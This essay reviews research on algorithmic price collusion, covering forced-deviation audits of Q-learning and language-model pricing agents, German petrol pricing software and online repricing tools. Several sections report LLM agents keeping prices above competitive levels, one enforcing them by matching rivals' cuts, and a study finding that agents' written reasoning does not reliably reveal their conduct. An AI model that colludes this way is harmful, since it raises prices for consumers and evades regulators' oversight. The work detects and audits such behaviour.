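In many electricity markets, power plants submit bids and an operator chooses the cheapest combination that meets demand. The same few firms bid against each other day after day. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, studied whether learning agents that bid for four plants would collude. They define tacit collusion as a few firms' ability to coordinate, with or without an explicit agreement, to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. They also test for enforcement, which is not part of this definition.

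The simulated network had seven locations, each with its own price. Every agent chose how steeply its bids rose above its plant's true cost. Each agent saw its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids. The agents learned through deep reinforcement learning over 100,000 rounds. The researchers varied demand, the cost differences between plants, and whether the power lines had capacity limits to create 18 markets.

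Markups over cost were modest without limits on the power lines and much higher with them. The plants could together produce 157 megawatts and demand was 66, 85 or 96 megawatts, so any three plants could have supplied everyone if the lines had room. When a line is full, customers beyond it depend on the plants on their side, and those plants can charge more without coordinating with rivals. The researchers measured markups against the price in a market where every plant bids its true cost. That price can be lower than the Nash benchmark, so a markup over it isn't necessarily supracompetitive.

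The researchers picked three markets that looked suspicious and suitable for testing, all with line limits, and ran three tests on each. First, they made one plant bid for maximum immediate profit and watched the others. Second, they retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Third, they started from the learned bids and let each plant in turn switch to its most profitable bid, to see whether early gains gave way to lower profits.

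| Market | Rivals punished the deviation | Bids after retraining without memory or patience | Early gains, then lower profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | No consistent fall; punishment disappeared | Mostly |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, by two of three rivals | No consistent fall; punishment disappeared | Yes |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | Close to the original | No |

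Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the two low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion, while the third reflects market power created by the network. The best evidence for collusion is that rivals punished the deviation in both low-demand markets. They cut their bids, which reduced the deviating plant's profit, and later returned towards their earlier bids.

The retraining test supports Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's conclusion less strongly than they suggest. They expected agents without memory or patience to bid more competitively, but the agents did not do so consistently. They count the test as supportive because punishment disappeared, but agents cannot punish a deviation they do not remember. In the original pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues, removing memory brought profits down almost to the competitive level. Here bids stayed mostly high, so the threat of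 punishment may have contributed little to them. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also acknowledge that network limits explain part of the high prices in these markets.

The third test cannot distinguish a cartel from a learning error. The timid traders in the noisy financial market would probably pass it, because either could gain by trading more and both would earn less once they competed.

The training method also helped the agents. Each agent placed its bids alone, but during training, the part of the software that judged its choices could use information from the whole market, which rival power companies would not normally share. Repeating the experiment with fully separate training would show whether the punishment still emerges. In the third market, where there was no punishment, adding capacity to the crowded lines would probably lower prices more than any restriction on the bidding software.

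## Testing whether anyone would punish a cheat

In the electricity markets, the best evidence of collusion came from making one plant change its bid and watching how its rivals reacted. Tran and Yu developed this kind of test into a full audit of Q-learning programs, small language models they trained themselves, and thirteen language models given only a prompt. The agents played either the two-seller logit market or a version of Kyle's trading market, usually with two informed traders.

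### Evidence that is not enough

A high profit index doesn't show why profits are high. Tran and Yu trained two kinds of pricing agent. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds charged about 2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but one ignored a price cut while the other matched it in full.

Prices that move together are also weak evidence of punishment, because even a seller that maximizes only current profit lowers its price by 29% to 44% of a rival's cut in this market, depending on the prices and the size of the cut.

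Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, measured the same effect among agents that set prices from a Q-learning table. When the rival could see the price cut, ordinary best responses accounted for a third to a half of what had looked like punishment. The evidence that the rest was learned punishment was inconclusive, but the test had only about an even chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find.

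Fish and colleagues treated the mild price reactions of their GPT-4 agents as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu told agents using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to ignore future profit, and these agents reacted twice as strongly even though they had nothing to gain from punishing anyone. The method also doesn't work if a cartel's prices never change, because there are no reactions to measure.

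What agents write is no more conclusive, because a seller can fear a price war that its rival would never start.

Lee and Park compared what nine models wrote about their pricing with what they did. They listed the influences that each model mentioned, such as a competitor's price, and tested statistically which ones were evident in its behaviour. Models that described these influences accurately were not clearly more or less collusive than the others. GPT-5 was the most accurate and still earned more than the competitive profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive, was less accurate about the influences but open about its cooperative intentions.

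Lee and Park conclude that monitoring an agent's reasoning cannot be a safeguard by itself, though they accept that a regulator could have recognised coordination in what the Claude models wrote. Their measure of conduct is also limited, because it counts any price above the rival's last price as cooperative, which doesn't show how the seller would respond to a cheat.

### A cut from 1.81 to 1.63

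Tran and Yu's main test starts by copying a running market, including the price history and the agents' notes. Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.81. In one copy, the researchers cut one seller's price by 10%, to 1.63, for one period. They leave the other copy alone, let both continue, and compare the rival's prices in the two.

If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the altered market and 1.81 in the untouched one, it has matched the whole cut, which is a response of 1. A seller that maximised only its current profit would charge about 1.62 if its competitor charged 1.81 and about 1.54 if its competitor charged 1.63, which is a response of 0.43. Only a response above 0.43 therefore suggests punishment.

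The next table shows whether the price cut is profitable if the cheat returns to 1.81 after one period and its rival returns a period later. Gains are given as multiples of one period's competitive profit, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Rival's price after the cut | Response | Cheat's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0 | +0.18 |
| 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 1.63 | 1 | −0.24 |

A rival's ordinary best response is enough to cancel the gain from a price cut, so an unprofitable cut is poor evidence of punishment by itself. Tran and Yu look for both an unprofitable cut and a response stronger than the best response.

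Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a market could diverge even if nobody cheated. To prevent this, the researchers gave both copies the same random draws. When they ran pairs of copies without any forced cut, models on the researchers' own computers gave identical answers in 94–98% of calls, but models reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23–45%. These mismatches make the OpenAI results less precise but don't bias them.

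### Placebos, new units and known punishers

The audit includes placebo agents that cannot collude or have no reason to, such as a trader with no informed rival or a seller instructed to count only current profit. If a placebo behaves like the agent under test, collusion is not needed to explain the behaviour. For example, Qwen3-32B agents lowered their prices by 0.51 for each unit of a rival's large price cut, more than a best response would require. But the placebo version lowered its prices by 0.48, so the response was probably not a strategy for protecting future profit.

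Changing the units can reveal that a seller follows a fixed pricing rule. If every cost and every customer's valuation becomes ten times larger, the competitive price rises from 1.47 to 14.73 and the monopoly price from 1.92 to 19.25. Prices under any equilibrium strategy, collusive or not, would also rise tenfold. But a seller that always adds 0.50 to its cost would raise its price only from 1.50 to 10.50. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, its price would fall from 0.06 to −0.94.

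In the trading market, the researchers varied the amount of noise trading. Suppose each of two informed traders always orders b units per unit of the asset's value. Let s be the size of noise orders relative to the variation in value. If the market maker's price impact stays at its competitive level, an index of how far the traders hold back their orders is

4 × (1 − √2 × b/s)

where 0 is competitive and 1 is a cartel. With b = 0.88, the index is −6.0 when s is 0.5 and +1.5 when s is 2. Two Qwen3-8B agents came close to this, with −5.1 and +1.4. They looked fiercely competitive in one market and more restrained than a cartel in the other, although they had barely changed how they traded. An index that stays constant would not prove that agents have a strategy, but one that moves this much is good evidence that they don't.

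The last check is whether the audit detects agents that do punish. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B sellers to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price. The sellers' response was 1.72 per unit of the cut, and cheating lost money. In trading, agents with similar instructions increased their orders by 0.34 per unit of value if they could see the rival's orders. If they saw only the total of all orders, the response was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Failing to find punishment is therefore much weaker evidence that there is none when traders cannot see each other's orders.

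### Q-learning programs

In the pricing market, Q-learning programs responded to a cheat by cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as the cheat had, which left the cheat worse off. This agrees with the original forced-deviation experiment by Calvano and colleagues.

In trading with ordinary noise, the programs did not respond to the deviation, and the deviating trader gained about 23% of a period's competitive profit. With synchronous updating, the programs stopped holding back their orders, as Dou and colleagues' explanation predicts.

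Tran and Yu found only a small response in quiet markets, where Dou and colleagues had found good evidence of punishment. The response was about 0.4 units per unit of value, compared with about 167 for a competitive order in that market. Trading more was still profitable, though the gain was only about 1% of a period's competitive profit, and a threat this weak would not sustain a cartel.

Even the result for pricing applies only to a seller that cheats once and then returns to its old strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. They also calculated the most profitable plan of any length against each program's frozen strategy, and it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already playing a best response in only one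 pair.

This is hard to reconcile with the loss of about 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues reported. Shorter training explains only some of the gap, because five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, could still have gained 10.4%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the older figure covers only a single changed price, after which the program returns to its usual strategy. But Calvano and colleagues described their calculation as a comparison with a best response, so someone should run both calculations on the same programs.

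Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also question what the return to high prices shows. In about nine pairs out of ten, every possible combination of last period's prices eventually led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so those programs would have returned to them after any disturbance. When the researchers matched programs from different training runs and stopped them from learning, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

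They conclude that the programs have no punishment mechanism. That goes further than their evidence, because the rival's reaction, whatever causes it, makes a simple price cut unprofitable. But a cartel also has to deter cleverer ways of cheating, and these programs apparently do not. Prices stay high partly because neither program ever tries the kind of cheating that would be profitable.

### Training a language model to set prices

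Firms can also train a language model on its own results. Tran and Yu did this mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, the model typically charged 8.60, more than four times the monopoly price, and earned 13% of the competitive profit.

During training, the model played in groups of eight sessions, each 16 periods long. The training method credited each price with the profit from that period onwards, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period. Prices that did better than the group's average became more likely, and those that did worse became less likely. If the model made the same choice in all eight sessions, it learned nothing from them.

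The model learned different behavior depending on its rival in training. The table shows the first run of each kind. After each of these runs, the researchers paired the model with a copy of itself. Gains are again in units of one period's competitive profit.

| Rival in training | Price against a copy | Response to a 10% cut | Cheat's gain over nine periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
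| A program that copies its last price | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A program that often cheats | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost whatever its rival did. That happens to be close to the competitive margin of 0.47, so cutting the price loses money even though the rival doesn't respond. When the researchers made all prices ten times larger, the model still added about 0.50 and earned only 11% of the competitive profit. Its copies never cheated systematically, so it had no experience from which to learn to react.

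The price-copying program matched any price cut one period later, and the model playing against it learned to keep its price at the monopoly level. A version that received no credit for future profit cut its price almost to the competitive level. The version that did receive credit had learned to avoid cuts that would be matched, but it had never seen a rival cut first and had not learned to deter one from doing so. In all three runs, when it was paired with a copy of itself, either seller could have earned more by undercutting the other.

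The third rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of all periods. It stopped cutting its price for ten periods if the model responded with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the rival's own price. The model never learned to start price wars. Instead, it learned to copy the low price, which was profitable because the rival had usually returned to the monopoly price by then. So the model was exploiting its rival, not punishing it. But when two copies of the model played each other, the same habit made a large price cut unprofitable.

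Responding to a cheat with a price war would have earned about 5% more over a session than the best alternative. The model rarely learned this, because in each run it chose a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. Larger models might not have done better, since four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters chose a price war only twice in 31,543 responses before any training.

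Q-learning programs, which try every price at random, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had thirty times as much experience as the language model. When their experience was closer to the language model's, they learned it in only one of 50 runs.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war during training. The model learned to wage price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced one. Copies of the model from those three runs settled at a price of 2.00. They only matched a 10% cut from that price, so the cheat came out ahead.

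### A cartel that barely holds

The model trained against the cheat enforced high prices in four of nine runs, though only narrowly in two of them. In three other runs, its copies kept prices high and matched a 10% cut, but the cheat still profited from the cut. In the remaining two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

Both copies charge 2.00 at first. If one cuts its price to 1.80, it gains 0.395 of a period's competitive profit. In the next period, the cheat returns to 2.00 while the other copy drops to 1.80, and the cheat loses 0.434. If each keeps matching the other's previous price, they take turns being the cheaper seller, so the cut is profitable unless the discount factor is above 0.395/0.434, or about 0.91.

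At a discount factor of 0.95, the cheat gains 0.20 from this exchange over the nine periods that the audit counts, but loses 0.18 if the exchange continues forever. Close verdicts can therefore depend on how many periods the researchers count. With only nine runs, the true share of runs with enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

Small price cuts were profitable even when the other copy matched them, because the sellers were charging more than the monopoly price of 1.92 and a small cut moved both of them towards a more profitable price. A 20% cut lost money. The number of runs in which the sellers enforced high prices also changed with the training method and the model. They did so in all three runs with a different training algorithm, and in three of nine with larger Qwen models or a small Llama model.

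The audit could still distinguish the two kinds of trained seller in a mixed market, where both charged 2.00. The seller trained against the cheat matched its rival's price cut, so the rival lost money by cutting. The seller trained against the price-copying program ignored the cut, and the rival that made it gained 0.40. An investigator with only the price record would have seen both sellers charging the same price throughout.

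### What prompted models did and wrote

Most of the models that Tran and Yu prompted without training did not punish a cheat. They tested six open models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and the prices ranged from just above the competitive price to well above the monopoly price. In six of the seven tests, the price index moved when they changed the currency unit, so the models seem to have been anchoring on familiar numbers. Several of the small trained models did this too. When the line "Reference price: 1.34." was added to the prompt, 16 of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly that price almost every time.

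None of the prompted traders clearly punished a deviation either. Two of 140 tests found a significant response, about what chance alone would produce.

GPT-5.2 was the exception in pricing. Given the instructions and written notes from the GPT-4 experiment, it matched a 10% price cut almost exactly. Its response was 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a best response. But only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, about 1.81 and 1.87. One settled far above the monopoly price, one had sellers charging very different prices, two settled low, and two were still falling when they ended after 100 periods. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance.

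Tran and Yu retested the two cartel-like sessions by forcing six price cuts in each, and the rival matched every cut in full. They then restarted the session at 1.81 with the same history and notes but told the agents that only current profit counted. The notes still said to match a price cut, but the response fell to 0.40, about the level of a best response. So the matching depended on future profit, as it should in a cartel. This is good evidence that prompted models can sometimes enforce high prices without communicating, although Tran and Yu chose these sessions after seeing their prices.

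GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but none of them retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could message each other, roughly four in five of the messages the researchers analysed proposed acting together. But none threatened the other trader, and neither trader responded when the other stopped cooperating.

### Agents that nobody can copy

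All these results come from two stylised markets, and the trained models had at most 4 billion parameters and trained for only about 100,000 periods of play. Larger models or longer training might produce strategies that these runs did not. The audit would also miss a seller that tolerates one price cut but punishes repeated cheating.

Copying the market is harder outside the laboratory, where a competition authority usually cannot duplicate two rival firms' agents, with all their notes and history, and force one to cheat. Tran and Yu suggest testing the agents in a replica of their market, or comparing forced price cuts across similar markets, which would give less precise results.

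*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a less demanding test. An authority could stop the programs from learning, record what price each would charge after every possible pair of past prices, and map where each pair leads. In a collusive equilibrium, many paths on the map should pass through a low-price punishment before returning to high prices.

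Among 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, features of these maps correlated with the profit index at 0.57 to 0.67. The method needs no data on costs or demand. But the correlation does not show that the maps detect enforcement, because the profit index cannot detect it. The method would also be much harder to use on a language-model agent, whose next price can depend on pages of notes as well as past prices.

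An authority that finds no punishment cannot assume that prices are competitive. In some of their markets, Arslan and colleagues hid each seller's prices from its rival and allowed no messages, so no seller could punish a price cut. Prices were still higher when the same two sellers kept meeting than when the pairings changed regularly. A search for punishment would have found nothing in these markets, but in most of those cases a check for profitable price changes showed that a seller could have earned more by charging a different price.

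## Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Economists who study real markets usually have only a record of prices and must infer the rest. The best-known such study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined German petrol stations after self-learning pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had local rivals, but in the smallest markets they rose only if every station adopted it.

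Germany has unusually good data on petrol prices. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public database within a minute, and websites and phone apps show the prices to drivers. The aim was to help drivers find cheap petrol, but stations can use the same data to watch each other. *Are temporary value-added tax reductions passed on to consumers?* (2020) reports that German stations changed their prices 15 times a day on average, while French stations typically changed theirs once.

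### Which stations had the software?

Nobody outside the firms knew which stations used pricing software. Even the list of suppliers is uncertain. A trade magazine wrote in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to German stations since the summer, but a2i later told the economists that it had never been active in Germany.

Assad and colleagues therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the four economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team used four markers of automated pricing: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed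 most. If the weeks for at least two markers fell within a four-week period, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this condition, and most of the changes came in summer 2017.

The timing matters because the test can label stations as adopters by chance. Every station has a week of greatest change for each marker, even if nothing important happened. If these four weeks fell at random over three years, about a quarter of stations would have at least two in the same four-week period. Ignoring statistically weak changes would lower that share. But chance matches would be spread over all three years, with only about 8% in any one summer, so the cluster in 2017 is much better evidence of adoption than the 20% figure.

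### Why the brand's choice helps

Even a perfect list of adopters would not show how the software affected margins. Skilled managers might be more likely to buy it and might have earned higher margins without it. Struggling stations might also buy it, which would make the software look less profitable than it was.

To separate the software's effect from these reasons for buying it, the economists used an instrument, something that influences adoption but affects margins in no other way. They chose the decision by a station's brand, such as Shell or Esso, to adopt the software. Brands often help stations pay for new technology. In 1997, for example, Mobil offered US station owners a $1,000 rebate on new pumps that cost up to $17,000 each. Brands did not announce their decisions about the software, so the economists used the share of each brand's stations that seemed to have adopted it.

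Suppose 60% of brand A's stations and 10% of brand B's adopt the software, and margins then rise by 0.5 cents per litre more at brand A than at brand B. If adoption alone explains the difference, the software adds 0.5/(0.6 − 0.1), or 1 cent per litre, at each station that uses it. An individual manager's skill no longer affects the estimate, as long as skilled managers are not concentrated in one brand.

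The method fails if brand A changed something else at the same time, such as moving pricing decisions from its stations to headquarters. That could shift several markers at once, look like adoption and raise margins without any learning software. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also used local broadband quality as an instrument, because most pricing software needs a good internet connection. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger, which makes a change in brand policy a less likely explanation.

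### Margins rose when every rival adopted

Adopting pricing software raised margins by about 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov's summary of the version accepted for publication. Stations with no rival in their postcode saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all of them adopted than if none did, but did not rise if only some adopted.

The estimated increase in margins varies between versions. In two-station markets where both adopted, it is 28% in Assad's 2020 working paper and 38% in the 2021 draft. A notice for a 2024 talk from MSI gives 30% for markets of two or three stations. The share of stations classed as adopters fell from about 30% in the 2021 draft, which used three markers, to about 20% later. In all these versions, margins rose in small markets only when every station adopted.

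In the 2021 draft, the 38% increase in margin was 3.2 cents per litre, which implies an original margin of about 8.4 cents. The pump price rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

The stations without rivals provide some of the best evidence that the software affected competition. If the software had only improved forecasts of demand or wholesale prices, those stations should have gained too. In the 2021 draft, their average margins did not change significantly, and their highest prices fell.

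Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but not more likely to answer a price rise. Quick matching can keep prices high by making price cuts unprofitable. For example, two stations that each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 12 cents a litre each earn €12 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 10 cents and sells 150 litres an hour, it earns €15 an hour until the other matches the cut. Both then sell 100 litres and earn €10 an hour. Over a 14-hour day at the lower price, the cut is profitable only if the rival takes more than 5.6 hours to respond.

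This could also explain why one adopter was not enough. A station that reacts slowly has little reason to undercut one that reacts quickly, but the quick one can still profit by undercutting the slow one. That means both must react quickly for neither to have a reason to cut prices.

Quick matching is weak evidence of punishment, though. In the example, the second station earns €10 an hour by matching the cut. If it kept its old price and sold only 50 litres, it would earn €6, so matching is its best response. Some of this result is also unsurprising because the study used response speed as one of its markers for identifying adopters, but that does not explain why stations reacted faster only to cuts.

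This effect does not require learning software either. In 2015, Shell promised German loyalty-card holders that it would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. Earlier studies found that average petrol prices rose very soon afterwards. The promise does not explain the later rise in margins, because the 2021 results barely changed when the economists excluded Shell stations and their direct competitors.

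### The year before margins rose

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude, since simulated Q-learning programs also need a long time to settle. If faster reactions alone had raised margins, the effect should have appeared much sooner.

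But the programs could hardly have learned by trial and error as slowly as those in the original simulations, which needed 850,000 periods on average. A station that changes its price 15 times a day makes only about 5,500 changes a year. The commercial software must have used a faster method or trained on past data. If it had already learned to collude from past data, there would have been less reason to expect a delay.

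It is also unclear whether the software could have learned to collude. In a2i's published description, a neural network predicts results from prices, traffic and other data, and the program then chooses prices. The description leaves out how much weight the program gives to future profit. A program that only adapts to rivals' past prices and maximises its current profit cannot reach a collusive equilibrium, as noted in the 2021 draft.

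People may have caused the delay instead. Managers might have restricted the software at first and given it more freedom as they came to trust it. A supplier could also have updated its program for many stations at once.

The delay leaves little data on the period of higher margins. The 2021 draft covers January 2016 to December 2018, so a market that adopted in summer 2017 has only about six months of data after its first year. A supply problem in late 2018 that hit these markets harder than others could look like the result of learning.

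### What the price record leaves out

If the test for adoption misses some adopters, a direct comparison will understate the software's effect because those stations end up in the comparison group. The brand method can instead overstate the effect. Suppose the test misses half the adopters in the two-brand example. Adoption then appears to be 30% at brand A and 5% at brand B, so the same 0.5-cent difference in margins implies an effect of 2 cents, twice the true figure. Random errors like this can exaggerate an effect but can't create one if the software doesn't affect margins.

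The economists also couldn't see which program each station used. Sharing a supplier might in itself raise rivals' prices, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol-pricing software.

Cost estimates are another source of error. The study estimates a station's fuel cost from wholesale prices at the nearest of eight refinery and storage areas, but the station's actual contract or delivery costs may differ. If delivery costs rose by 1 cent per litre and the station passed this on to drivers, its measured margin would increase by about 12% even though it earned nothing extra. Cost increases would produce the pattern in the study only if they were concentrated among adopters with rivals, so they are a possible explanation but not an obvious one.

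The competitive margin is even harder to determine. Germany's Cartel Office concluded in 2011 that most stations away from motorways charged more than they would under effective competition, so stations without the software may also have priced above competitive levels. Without the competitive and monopoly benchmarks, nobody can calculate a profit index for these markets.

Researchers also cannot force a station to cut its price, as they can with a program in a laboratory. But if a software failure left one station's price too low for a few hours, economists might be able to use the accident instead, by comparing its rivals' reactions with the behaviour of stations elsewhere. They would still need to know that the low price was an accident.

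I put considerable weight on the finding that the software weakened competition when every rival adopted it, and much less on the claim that the programs learned to punish price cuts.

### Price cycles that look like coordination

Petrol prices often move in Edgeworth cycles, the repeated undercutting and sudden jumps that Klein's simulations produced. Once the price is close to cost, each station waits for another to raise its price, because the first to do so loses customers. Eventually one raises its price, and the others follow but charge slightly less.

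These cycles are hard to classify. They can arise without an agreement, and the frequent price cuts look like fierce competition, but the average price stays above cost. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who formalised the theory in 1988, thought their model could be viewed as a theory of tacit collusion.

A change in the cycle can also raise average margins. Suppose margins fall steadily from 16 cents to 4 before jumping back, so they average 10. If stations instead raise prices when margins reach 8 cents, the average rises to 12, although the highest price is the same. Stations in such a market would also respond to rivals' price cuts with their own, much as the German adopters did. However, the 2021 draft found that the whole range of prices generally moved up at adopting stations with rivals, so earlier jumps alone probably don't explain the result.

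Stations can use the timing of price jumps to coordinate. Tveito (2019) studied more than 13 years of prices from almost all Norwegian stations. The largest chain led a change from irregular jumps to a jump every Monday, which had no substantial effect on margins. The second-largest chain later led the others to add a jump every Thursday, a few months after a merger increased its market share. Tveito describes how this price leadership let the chains agree on and sustain higher margins. A regular cycle therefore does not by itself show that margins have risen, and stations can coordinate without software that learns.

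### Screening for cartels

Competition authorities use statistical screens to decide which markets to investigate. These screens check prices or bids for patterns that cartels often produce, such as prices that barely move when costs change or a sudden rise in margins. A screen for unusually stable prices could easily miss the German stations that adopted pricing software, because frequent price changes were one of the signs of adoption.

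Screens also raise many false alarms when cartels are rare. Suppose 100 of 5,000 local markets contain a cartel, and a screen detects 80% of cartels but wrongly flags 5% of the other markets. It will flag 80 markets with cartels and 245 without, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be correct. Investigators can narrow the list by checking for cost changes, mergers and price cycles, but they still need evidence of how the sellers reached their prices. The Competition and Markets Authority says it is screening for algorithmic collusion, and that screens do not replace legal and economic analysis.

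### Evidence since the German study

Field evidence is still scarce. The authority's March 2026 review lists only two real-world studies of algorithmic collusion, the German petrol study and one on online shops. It lists none that repeats the German analysis in another country's petrol market.

A newer study from Melbourne shows that petrol retailers can achieve similar margin increases by sharing data. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes the research, which economist David Byrne presented and which uses seven years of prices from individual stations. The largest retailers used a private price-sharing platform to negotiate coordinated pricing, and margins in the market rose by about 30%. This is close to the estimates for German markets where every station adopted pricing software, so the size of an increase is weak evidence of whether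 programs or people caused it.

In California, drivers sued several large petrol retailers, including BP, Marathon and Walmart, in June 2026. According to Reuters (Stempel, 2026), they allege that the retailers coordinated high prices through an AI tool that uses data from competing stations. The tool comes from Kalibrate, which also had contracts with two petrol brands in Germany. According to the complaint, as quoted by CSP Daily News, drivers pay surcharges that oil and refining costs, environmental rules and taxes cannot explain.

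An unexplained surcharge is weak evidence of collusion, because it could also reflect an unmeasured cost or ordinary market power. If the drivers' lawyers obtain company records through the case, they may learn which stations used the software, when they adopted it and what data it received. Assad and colleagues had to infer adoption and its timing from prices, and they could not observe the data the software received.

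## Online shops where one seller reacts and another commits

Among online shops, prices can rise because only some sellers have pricing software, whereas in the smallest German petrol markets, margins rose only if every station had it. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that a shop that changes its prices slowly has good reason to charge more when it knows a faster rival will react, even if neither seller threatens the other or agrees to anything.

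### Five shops selling allergy drugs

In a 2021 draft, Brown and MacKay studied Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, the five largest US online sellers of over-the-counter allergy drugs. They collected hourly prices for seven brands, including Claritin and Zyrtec, from April 2018 to October 2019. They call the shops A to E without saying which is which.

| Shop | When it can change prices | Price of the same product, compared with A |
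|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | |
| B | At any hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The two fastest shops, A and B, seem to watch the slow ones. After shop D changed a product's price on a Sunday, A changed its own price for that product about 0.8 more times over the next three days than in weeks when D could have changed the price but didn't, an increase of 13%. B made 0.3 more changes, an increase of 34%. A common change in costs or demand probably doesn't explain this, because the fast shops would then have changed their prices before D did.

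The slow shops might charge more because they pay more for shipping. Brown and MacKay checked this with products that come in the same packaging but contain different numbers of tablets. Shipping costs should be about the same for each, so they show up in the part of the price that does not depend on the number of tablets. That part did not explain most of the price gaps. It is harder to rule out that the slow shops' customers care less about price.

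### Why the slow seller charges more

Suppose two shops buy a pack of tablets for $10, and each shop's weekly sales are

80 − 10 × its own price + 8 × its rival's price

If both sellers set their prices once a week at the same moment, the competitive benchmark is $15, and each sells 50 packs and earns $250. One seller then buys software that lets it change its price every hour.

The slow shop considers charging $16. If the fast shop stayed at $15 all week, the slow shop would sell 40 packs and earn only $240. But the fast shop's most profitable response to $16 is $15.40, so it soon raises its price. The slow shop then sells about 43 packs and earns $259, while the fast shop earns $292.

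Brown and MacKay write the slow shop's profit as a weighted average of the time before and after its rival reacts:

(1 − α) × π(p₁, p₂) + α × π(p₁, R(p₁))

Here p₁ is the slow shop's price, p₂ is the fast shop's price at the start of the week, and R(p₁) is the fast shop's best reply. If customers arrive evenly and the fast shop sets its price n times a week, then α = (n − 1)/n. The table gives the outcome in the two-shop example.

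| Fast shop sets its price | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | $15.00 | $15.00 | $250 | $250 |
| Every day | $15.98 | $15.39 | $259 | $291 |
| Every hour | $16.17 | $15.47 | $259 | $299 |

This is the same kind of price leadership without punishment that appeared among language-model agents, except that here the difference in speed determines which seller leads.

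Neither shop has a reason to remove that difference. When both are slow, either one gains by speeding up. Once one has sped up, the other would lose by matching it, because two hourly shops would go back to charging $15. In Brown and MacKay's model, sellers that can choose their speed therefore end up with different speeds. In a letter to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown warn that a fast algorithm can look competitive because the shop using it charges less than its rivals, yet still raise prices at every shop.

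To estimate the effect on allergy drugs, Brown and MacKay fitted a larger version of the model to the five shops' prices and market shares, then compared it with a simulated market in which all five set prices simultaneously. They estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%. These figures depend on the model, because nobody observed the same shops without fast software. In the two-shop example, the slow shop's price is less than 5% above the fast shop's, while the gaps in the data are 28% and 33%. Differences between the shops' customers probably account for much of those gaps.

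### When both sellers commit to a rule

A pricing program also commits its owner to a rule until someone changes the program. Brown and MacKay show that if both sellers commit this way, very simple rules based on the rival's current price can support even the monopoly price.

In the two-shop example, the monopoly price is $25. Suppose one shop's program always matches the other shop's price. The other shop then sets the price for both, and it does best at $25, which earns each shop $450 a week. The matching shop could now earn $720 by charging $22, but its program keeps the price at $25. This commitment not to undercut, which is almost the opposite of a threat, keeps prices high.

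Careless pricing rules can produce absurd prices. Brown and MacKay mention a book on Amazon that two sellers priced using software. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million.

### Programs that reset prices upwards

Many merchants on Amazon use repricing tools, which typically undercut the cheapest rival. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that merchants who started using such a tool cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. The companies that sell these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price in the hope that its competitors will follow.

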